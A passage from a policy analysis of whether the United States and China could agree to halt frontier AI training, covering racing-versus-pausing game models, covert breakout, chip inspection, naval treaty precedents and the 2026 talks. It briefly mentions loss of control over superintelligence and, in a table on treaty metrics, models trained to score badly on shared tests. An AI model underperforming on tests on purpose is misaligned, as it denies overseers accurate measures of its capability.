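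Lieshout also cites the view that states generally avoid risks when they stand to gain and accept them when they stand to lose. A government that thinks it is losing may gamble on the race even though falling further behind would hurt it badly. Risk aversion therefore gives leaders a better reason to halt than it gives followers, unless the follower thinks the worst outcome would threaten its survival.

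*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cooperation reduces both the risk that an opponent gains a decisive strategic advantage and the dangers the two sides share. A halt would then protect a state against the worst loss of rank, so a state that cares intensely about rank should value a halt more. Even the leading state might not want a large lead. Brundage and Werner worry that Beijing might speed up plans to invade Taiwan if it came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, though in April 2025 they didn't think it saw AI that way yet.

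Pessimism about the race can have the same effect as risk aversion, even when states care only about the average gap. If the leader and the follower each give themselves a 40% chance of their own better outcome, the leader expects an average lead of 6 points, while the follower expects the leader to be ahead by 14 on average. Both then prefer a freeze at any gap between 6 and 14 to the race. If each instead puts its own chance at 70%, the leader expects to be 18 points ahead and the follower expects to be only 2 behind, so there is no gap at which both prefer a freeze.

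More generally, an agreement is possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning the race add up to less than 100%. Only one side can win, so at least one must then be too pessimistic. An agreement based on that pessimism could collapse when the state discovers its mistake, for instance because its chip factories perform better than expected. An agreement based on risk aversion is less vulnerable to this, since it doesn't require either side to be wrong.

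We can learn little about these private estimates from public statements, because a government that thought it was losing would be unlikely to say so. Each side has some reason for confidence, the United States because of its chips and China because of its electricity and factories. Uncertainty about the technology itself may make a halt more attractive. Roussel and colleagues find that pausing is rational under a wider range of conditions when neither side is sure that superintelligence can be built, since neither can then be sure of winning. Their model also includes a 15% risk of catastrophe in a race, so the result does not come from relative position alone.

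### China's reasons for joining

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject an agreement on grounds of relative standing. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect China to join an agreement only if its leaders believe it will give China a comparative advantage, and states to undermine any rules that actually stop them from improving their position.

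They see two ways a halt would benefit China. China could cheat while American courts held American companies to the rules. Because China is behind in models and chips, it would also gain from "slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up".

The second gain largely depends on the first. If both sides complied with a freeze, China would stay 10 points behind, as it is now. It would close the gap only if it kept training in secret or if the agreement set a common ceiling. Dodge and Hochberg are right that a common ceiling would favour China even with perfect compliance, but that is an objection only to agreements that set one. Their argument against a freeze is about cheating, so its strength depends on what inspectors could detect.

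They could make a better case about chips, because a halt on training need not stop a follower from building chip factories, and the American lead depends partly on equipment that China can't yet make. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that such chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, in a middle section that they say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote. If that means the American advantage in computing power, now about 7 to 1, would halve in five years, it would be 3.5 to 1 by the end of a five-year pause like Plan A's. China might also catch up in chips without a halt, but the United States would meanwhile have used its advantage to train better models. A leader whose advantage is shrinking gives up more by pausing now than later, and it might reasonably ask for limits on chips as well.

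Their own proposal is that the United States deny chips and other inputs to China and its allies while developing AI as fast as it can. This suits a government that places a high value on rank and is confident of winning, but is much less suitable for one that doubts it will win, because the outcome would still depend on who wins the race.

Dodge and Hochberg probably describe China's motives fairly, since few governments sign security agreements that they expect to weaken them. If the same is true of the United States, and if each side considers only the certain effect on rank, no agreement is possible. But Finke points to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited present and future missile defences, each giving up a possible military advantage over the other. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Dodge and Hochberg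 would answer that the Soviet record of keeping treaties was extremely poor. The treaty's survival does not prove that both sides observed it, but it does show that two governments deeply concerned about rank could each see a benefit in a limit on both.

### A permanent second place

A follower may object that a halt would make its inferiority permanent. The freeze does so openly, because it writes the current ranking into law. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly allowed Japan about three tons of battleships for every five it allowed the United States or Britain. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio. According to Finke, several parties broke the treaty in spirit or outright, and Japan eventually gave notice that it would withdraw.

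A follower can still accept a settlement like this if the alternative looks worse. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* cites the 1993 border agreement between India and China, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed after the war of 1962. India kept what it held but accepted less than it wanted. China would be in India's position under an AI freeze.

If a ceiling gave both sides equal models, the United States would still be stronger because it has far more computing power. Suppose a state's strength is the capability of its model multiplied by its number of copies raised to the power 0.1, so that copies matter only a little. With equal models and seven times as many copies, the leader is about 21% stronger. It wins 55% of the time in a flat contest, with *m* at 1, and 98% of the time in a steep one, with *m* at 20. The ceiling would prevent the follower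 from making up for its shortage of chips with a better model, which would need a capability of 121 against the leader's 100.

This objection is especially strong for China. A halt that also banned research into more efficient training would deprive China of one of its best ways to catch up with the United States, while letting the United States keep its existing chips. China would object less if it expected to win future contests with more machines rather than better models.

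The follower fears that a halt would lock it into inferiority, while Dodge and Hochberg fear that a halt would improve China's position. Both can't be right about the same halt, because locking China into inferiority would keep the American lead safe. Each side may still expect the outcome that is worse for itself, and such pessimism about the agreement would weaken support for a halt, just as pessimism about the race strengthens it.

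### States outside the race

Most states can't afford to train a frontier model, so they give up almost nothing by promising not to train one. They and their neighbours can still download the model at 100. However, they would lose the better public models they would have received for free if the race had continued. That loss matters to a ministry whose tasks need a model at 105, but it changes little about the relative position of two states that would both have downloaded the same files.

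For states that rely on public models, the effect of a halt on their position relative to the leaders depends on its design. A freeze leaves their position unchanged. A ceiling at the public level of 100 helps them, because the leader comes down to the model they already use. A common ceiling at 110 may hurt them, because the rival, whose best model was no better than theirs, rises to 110 while they stay at 100 unless someone publishes a model at the new level. A middle power with its own developer, such as France, has more to lose than a state with none, because it would give up the hope of a better national model as well as future downloads.

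A long halt gives the two leading states reason to care what third states do, because it gives outsiders time to catch up. Lieshout argues that large differences in capability make states less sensitive to gaps in gains, and a modest gain for Portugal would hardly alarm the United States. But if a state that hadn't signed started at 70 and gained 10 points a year, it would reach the frozen leader in four years. Snidal's result, that rank matters less when there are many states, then no longer favours the agreement, because the signatories are standing still while another state improves.

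Finke therefore treats a non-signatory catching up as a likely reason for states to leave an agreement, and proposes that they be free to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is based on how long data centres take to build. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, and the quickest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows 12 months. If the signatories notice as soon as an outsider has the chips and begins to build, they could leave the agreement before the outsider's data centre is ready.

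## What terms could make a mutual halt acceptable

The benefit both sides get from a halt (*S* in the last section) could include money saved, but its largest source would probably be avoiding a disaster that would ruin them both. In May 2026 Roussel and colleagues published a model of such a disaster, in which two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make its development safer, and the winner may lose control of what it builds. If fear of this outcome doesn't make both pause, the terms of an agreement can still reduce what a cheater would gain or set a ranking that both sides can accept.

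### A danger that both sides share

The model has four main quantities (some of the letters had other meanings earlier):

- Δ is the capability gap, meaning how far the leader is ahead in its ability to develop superintelligence.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 it does as well as the winner.
- *C* is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.
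- σ is uncertainty about the technology. The higher it is, the less the gap decides who wins.

If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning follows the difference form of the contest function, with Δ as the lead and 1/σ as the steepness *k*.

A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost of 0.15 on the scale of Δ. But if a racing state wins, everyone faces a 15% chance of catastrophe.

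Suppose the two states are level, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, so pausing has an expected value of 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is less than 0.5 only if *C* is above 1.6, so a state will keep to a mutual pause if it thinks the catastrophe would be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the rival is already racing, pausing would leave a state with only an 18% chance of winning, and the state will keep racing unless *C* is above about 8.9.

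Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony", both states fear the catastrophe enough to pause. In "Preemption", the fear of losing outweighs the fear of catastrophe, and both race. In "Trust", each state will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races.

The pressure to race is greatest near parity, because a burst of speed can then decide who wins. But the formulas also have implications that are more encouraging for a negotiator. In the table, *W* is fixed at 1 and σ at 0.1. An outcome is stable if neither state would gain by changing only its own choice.

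| Gap Δ | Leader's chance if both choose alike | Mutual race is stable if *C* is below | Mutual pause is stable if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | Never stable | 3.9 |

At parity, a race can continue even if both states think a catastrophe would be eight times as bad as winning would be good. But once both have paused, less fear of catastrophe is needed to sustain the pause at parity than at any other gap, because each side has an even chance of winning, which it stands to lose by breaking the pause. A follower with a 5% chance has much less to lose. Near-parity therefore makes a halt hard to start but comparatively easy to keep, provided each side believes that the other has stopped.

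A pause is also easier to sustain when the winner's advantage, *W*, is smaller. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the level of *C* needed to sustain a pause at parity halves to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect. If nuclear weapons would protect the loser from conquest, as Fearon argues, then *W* is well below 1 for a nuclear power, so a sufficient deterrent can make a state less anxious about its rank in AI.

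The result depends heavily on the 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of experts, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But these surveys asked about AI in general, not about the extra danger from racing. Since the model assumes that pausing removes the danger entirely, it attributes the whole 15% to the race. If racing carried a 5% risk and gave the same boost, *C* would have to exceed 6.8 to sustain a pause at parity.

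The pause in the model is also temporary. One of the states still wins afterwards, and the leader is the favourite. That is a much better prospect for the leader than a decades-long halt with no winner, so the model understates what a leader would give up under a long halt.

Two of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports developing it and scientists broadly agree that doing so will be safe. Anyone can check the algebra, so this tie matters mainly for the paper's judgements, such as the choice of 15% and the claim that governments are taking the danger more seriously. As evidence for that claim, Roussel and colleagues cite Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, President Biden's executive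 order that year, and the safety institutes that followed. Events since then have been less encouraging. Dodge and Hochberg note that Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

### Whether open weights make rivals level

Even if near-parity in Δ encourages a race, open-weight models don't necessarily make one more likely, because states that download the same models can still differ in Δ. Δ combines computing power, research progress and the size of the economy, all of which affect a state's ability to build the next model. A download provides no chips and adds nothing to the economy. Two states could be equal in every contest that uses today's public models and still be far apart in Δ. The United States and China, for example, are far apart in computing power.

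Public models can still narrow Δ indirectly. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, so a follower that downloads a good one gets better help with its research. The leader gains less because it already has a better model. Developers also often publish their methods along with the weights. If this reduced Δ from 0.2 to 0.1, a race would be stable for *C* below 4.3 instead of 1.4, but a pause would also be stable for *C* above 2.8 instead of 3.6.

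A published model also lets rivals measure its developer's progress. Roussel and colleagues suspect that a moratorium would be stable in more situations if states were less sure who was ahead. They have not modelled this, but if they are right, open release might make a halt slightly harder to sustain. A government that hides its progress would have to weigh any gain in stability against the suspicion that secrecy creates.

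### What a secret programme would gain

Breakout is the secret or sudden resumption of forbidden training in order to gain a lead. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of what a secret programme could gain:

covert gain = normal yearly progress × fraction of normal speed × years undetected

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the highest score on its Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year. A secret programme that ran at a quarter of that speed for a year during a halt would gain about 3.5 points. The best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the frontier in early 2026, so a follower at their level that cheated in this way would close less than half of the gap.

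| Speed of secret programme | Undetected for 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 1.75 points | 3.5 points | 7 points |
| Half of normal | 3.5 points | 7 points | 14 points |
| Normal | 7 points | 14 points | 28 points |

The figure of a quarter is a guess. A secret programme would be slower than an ordinary one because it would have to hide its chips and could not recruit openly or learn from customers. But progress can be uneven. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, and that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2. A secret team might need few chips to make a similar discovery, and could gain far more from it than the table suggests.

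The value of a 3.5-point gain also depends on the kind of halt. Under a freeze, a follower that gained 3.5 points would still trail a leader that had been 8 points ahead. Under a common ceiling, the same gain would put it ahead of an equal rival, and the contest function is steepest at parity. A common ceiling therefore needs stricter inspection than a freeze.

A state that breaks out openly gains more per month than one that works in secret, but its rival has a chance to respond. At full speed, it gains about 1.2 points for each month before the other side restarts. A three-month head start is worth 3.5 points, the same as a year of secret work at quarter speed. A state that keeps its data centres and research teams ready to restart can therefore limit what a rival gains by leaving suddenly, although the same preparations would make its own breakout faster.

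The danger of losing control does not reliably deter slow cheating. If inspections cut a cheater's boost to a quarter of its full size, its chance of winning in the model's case of evenly matched states rises from 50% to only 59%. If the secret project is as dangerous as an open race, even a slight fear of catastrophe deters cheating, because it stops being worthwhile once *C* is above 0.04. But if the project is also only a quarter as dangerous, *C* must be above 3.2, twice the level that deters an open race. Fear of catastrophe can therefore deter a state from racing openly but leave it tempted by a smaller, safer secret project, so inspectors would still need to be able to catch modest programmes.

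### Inspectors and locked chips

Scher and colleagues would start by finding the chips. Intelligence agencies and police forces would combine supply-chain records, data on electricity use, reports from whistleblowers, and inspections of suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues do not think voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to data centres, since methods of checking chips remotely are immature. To enforce the ban on research, governments would also interview researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

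Limits built into AI chips could reduce the need for inspectors. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a security processor to every chip, inside a case that detects tampering. The processor could prove what the chip had been used for and, in some versions, block forbidden work. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the report.

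Neither side would trust a processor that the other had designed. One solution in the report is to put two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and have the device lock itself if their outputs disagree. International staff would also watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. Sampling at that rate would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged chips and a 99% chance of catching 5,000. It would have only about a 10% chance of catching 100, but training a frontier model takes thousands. The weak point is theft, because a spy may need to compromise only one device to copy a model out of the system.

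Chip locks can reduce the reward for defecting first. With ordinary chips, a government that leaves an agreement can start a large training run as soon as it has gathered enough of them. With locked chips, it must first defeat the locks or build new chips in an unmonitored factory, and its rivals may notice in time to respond. Finke describes a stronger version in which signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop training by withholding them. He does not count on this, and assumes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

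A defence ministry has good reason to fear such a lock, because a rival that can stop its chips from training may also be able to stop them from running models in a war. Aarne and Petrie recognise the problem and warn against letting one bloc design the other's security processors, because the designer could hide flaws in the licensing system. A lock would be easier for a military to accept if it governed only large training runs and could not interfere with existing models.

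Dodge and Hochberg argue that none of this can work, because the same model can write a legal brief, plan a phishing campaign and help design a protein on the same day, with no physical change for an inspector to see. They also say that computing time, weights, engineers and electricity cannot be inspected or limited. This is a strong argument against a treaty that bans particular uses of AI, but a halt on training only requires detecting thousands of chips working on one large run, whatever the model will be used for.

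Computing time is easier to monitor than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. A big data centre takes months to build and uses a lot of power, and few companies can make advanced chips. Their own plan to deny China chips also depends on governments knowing where chips go. They are more convincing about the difficulty of monitoring people and model weights. Weights are easy to copy, and an engineer can have a good idea without using a data centre. Interviews may not reveal much in a country where researchers could go to prison for talking to foreign inspectors. Inspection can therefore make a large secret training run difficult, but it offers much less assurance about secret research.

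### Ratios at sea

An agreement can also fix the two sides' relative strength directly. Naval powers tried this between the world wars, after a new kind of ship had upset the old ranking of fleets.

In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns where most earlier ones had four, and with turbines that made it faster. Older battleships became much less useful in a fleet action, and Britain had the most to lose because it had the most of them. It led in the new type by only one ship, and Germany began building its own. But Britain could not have preserved the value of its old fleet by choosing not to build *Dreadnought*, because Japan and the United States were already planning ships with many heavy guns.

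The older ships still had some use. In 1915 the British and French sent them to bombard forts at the Dardanelles. They were good enough against fixed targets, though mines sank several of them. A public AI model may be in a similar position when a much better private one appears. It can still translate documents, but its owner should not use it to compete against the new model.

The Washington Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted smaller shares. The treaty also limited each new ship to 35,000 tons and its guns to 16 inches, so that no country could repeat what *Dreadnought* had done simply by building a much larger ship.

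Japan wanted a ratio of 10 to 7 with the United States, which its planners thought would be enough to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. American codebreakers read the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 10 to 6. This intelligence helped the United States get better terms, and a state negotiating about AI today would have to worry about a rival gaining the same advantage.

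In return, the United States and Britain promised Tokyo not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. With no strong American base nearby, a smaller Japanese fleet could still hope to be sufficient for its most important task, defending its home waters. This was partly why Japan accepted an inferior rank. In an AI agreement, the leader might similarly promise not to break into the follower's nuclear command systems, although a secret intrusion would be much harder to detect than a fortress.

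The limits on battleships held for a long time. The signatories scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. Britain started two battleships in 1922, which the treaty specifically allowed, but none of the three leading navies began another until 1937.

Naval rivalry moved to other types of ship. The 1922 treaty allowed any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, so navies built many of exactly that size, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers secretly exceeded the limit. A treaty in 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The United States and Japan also converted four unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. The 1922 treaty limited carrier tonnage too, but few people realised how important carriers would become, and in the Pacific war they mattered more than battleships.

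The system ended because Japan no longer accepted a lower limit than Britain and the United States. Its relations with both had worsened after it invaded Manchuria in 1931, and in talks in 1934 it demanded the same upper limit for everyone. Both refused, and that December Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. Inspectors could not have prevented this, since Japan left openly and by the rules.

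### What a treaty could count in AI

AI is harder to monitor than battleships, which anyone could count in a harbour and which took years to build. Rendall and colleagues point out that measurements of what models can do are imprecise and often wrong.

| Quantity | What makes it measurable | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Few factories make them, and large sets need big buildings and a lot of power | Hidden stocks and differences in quality |
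| Operations used in training | Monitors can record them at known data centres | Better algorithms and data |
| Scores on shared tests | Both sides can run the same tests | Models that a state conceals or trains to score badly |

A ratio of test scores would mean little, because the scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every score on the Epoch index would change the ratios but not the differences. A treaty could instead limit the difference in scores, but neither side could be sure the other had submitted its best model.

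The number of training operations is a better measure, but it becomes less useful as training grows more efficient. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year, a fixed limit allows the equivalent of nine times as much training after two years. To keep capability steady, the treaty body would have to cut the limit by the same fraction every year or ban the research that makes training more efficient, as Scher and colleagues propose.

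Chips are the closest equivalent to battleships, so a treaty could copy the Washington Naval Treaty by limiting both the size of each training run and the ratio of the two sides' chips. The difficulty would be choosing the ratio. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and some American politicians want to keep the advantage at ten to one. Japan resented being limited to three fifths as much tonnage, so China would be unhappy with a seventh as many chips. If chips were a side's whole strength and *m* were 1, a ratio of 7 to 1 would give the United States an 88% chance of winning a contest, and a ratio of 5 to 3 would give it 63%. Moving to 5 to 3 would be a large concession, and an American government would probably want something in return, as Japan did in 1922.

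A limit on chips and training would also lead states to compete in other areas, such as deploying models faster, gathering better private data, or building more drones. Some of this competition might be harmless, but some could produce capabilities as militarily important as aircraft carriers became after the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships.

### Existing models, exit and military use

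Published proposals for limiting AI agree more about existing models than about how the limits should end.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Aarne and Petrie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Stay in use, on monitored chips if the set is large | Probably stay in use without restriction | Stay in use, subject to any rules built into the chips |
| How limits end | When AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, perhaps after decades | After five years, unless the parties extend them or agree new conditions | The parties can update the rules in the chips |
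| Military use | Training limits depend on the size of the run, not its purpose | Same kind of limit on training | Chips could verify activity at sensitive military sites |

A halt that leaves existing models in use would be much easier to accept than disarmament, because defence ministries could keep using those models as they do now. Inspectors also wouldn't need to judge whether a use is military. But they may still need to know what is happening in a military data centre, and few governments would let them look. A chip that could prove it had not taken part in a large training run, without revealing any data, would do much to solve this problem, but nobody has yet built one that both governments trust.

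Scher and colleagues want to see years of success in making AI do what people intend, strong controls on misuse, and a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI further before an agreement ends. A follower could take this to mean that it would stay behind permanently. Finke's five-year term is less intimidating. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the agreement's limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. However, companies that expected it to end would spend the five years preparing to restart, so the race might resume at a faster pace than before the halt.

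Finke looked at eight earlier treaties, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, and found that none specified the conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Most specified how a state could leave. The START treaty on nuclear arms required six months' notice, and its successor required three. Finke's proposed four months' notice for AI would be fairly short, since about 72% of the 86 agreements in one study had longer notice periods.

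A notice period reduces the reward for breakout as long as the departing state obeys the rules until the period ends. If normal training adds 14 points a year, a state that left without warning would gain about 4.7 points on a rival that needed four months to respond. If it gave notice, its rival could prepare and both could restart on the same day. The Washington Treaty's two-year notice period was useful for the same reason, since a battleship took three years or more to build.

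Fear of secret cheating could end an agreement that nobody had broken. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the danger that someone is secretly building superintelligence against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves. An exit clause makes leaving legal but does not help leaders judge whether their suspicions are right. They need inspections for that, or a way to ask the other side about a suspicious event and get an answer they can believe.

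### The talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though not about a halt. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that Washington was open to discussing shared risks at talks that weekend. In *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times confirmed that the first dialogue took place during trade negotiations in the United States.

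Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Washington to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Wu (2026) wrote in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the new working groups important.

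On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round of talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge. The plans contained no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. On 24 November, the Chinese business publication Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. In the accompanying essay, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

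These steps are small, but they resemble the start of the staged plan by Scher and colleagues, which begins with transparency and confidence-building measures. A government could use an incident channel to ask about a suspicious event. Shared testing methods could eventually let both sides measure capability on a common scale, which they would need in order to limit the gap between their models.

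Trump's stated reason for going no further was relative advantage. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is a good reason to reject rules that bind only American companies, or a ceiling that lets China catch up, but a weaker reason to reject a freeze, unless he expects the American lead to grow or thinks China would cheat and get away with it.
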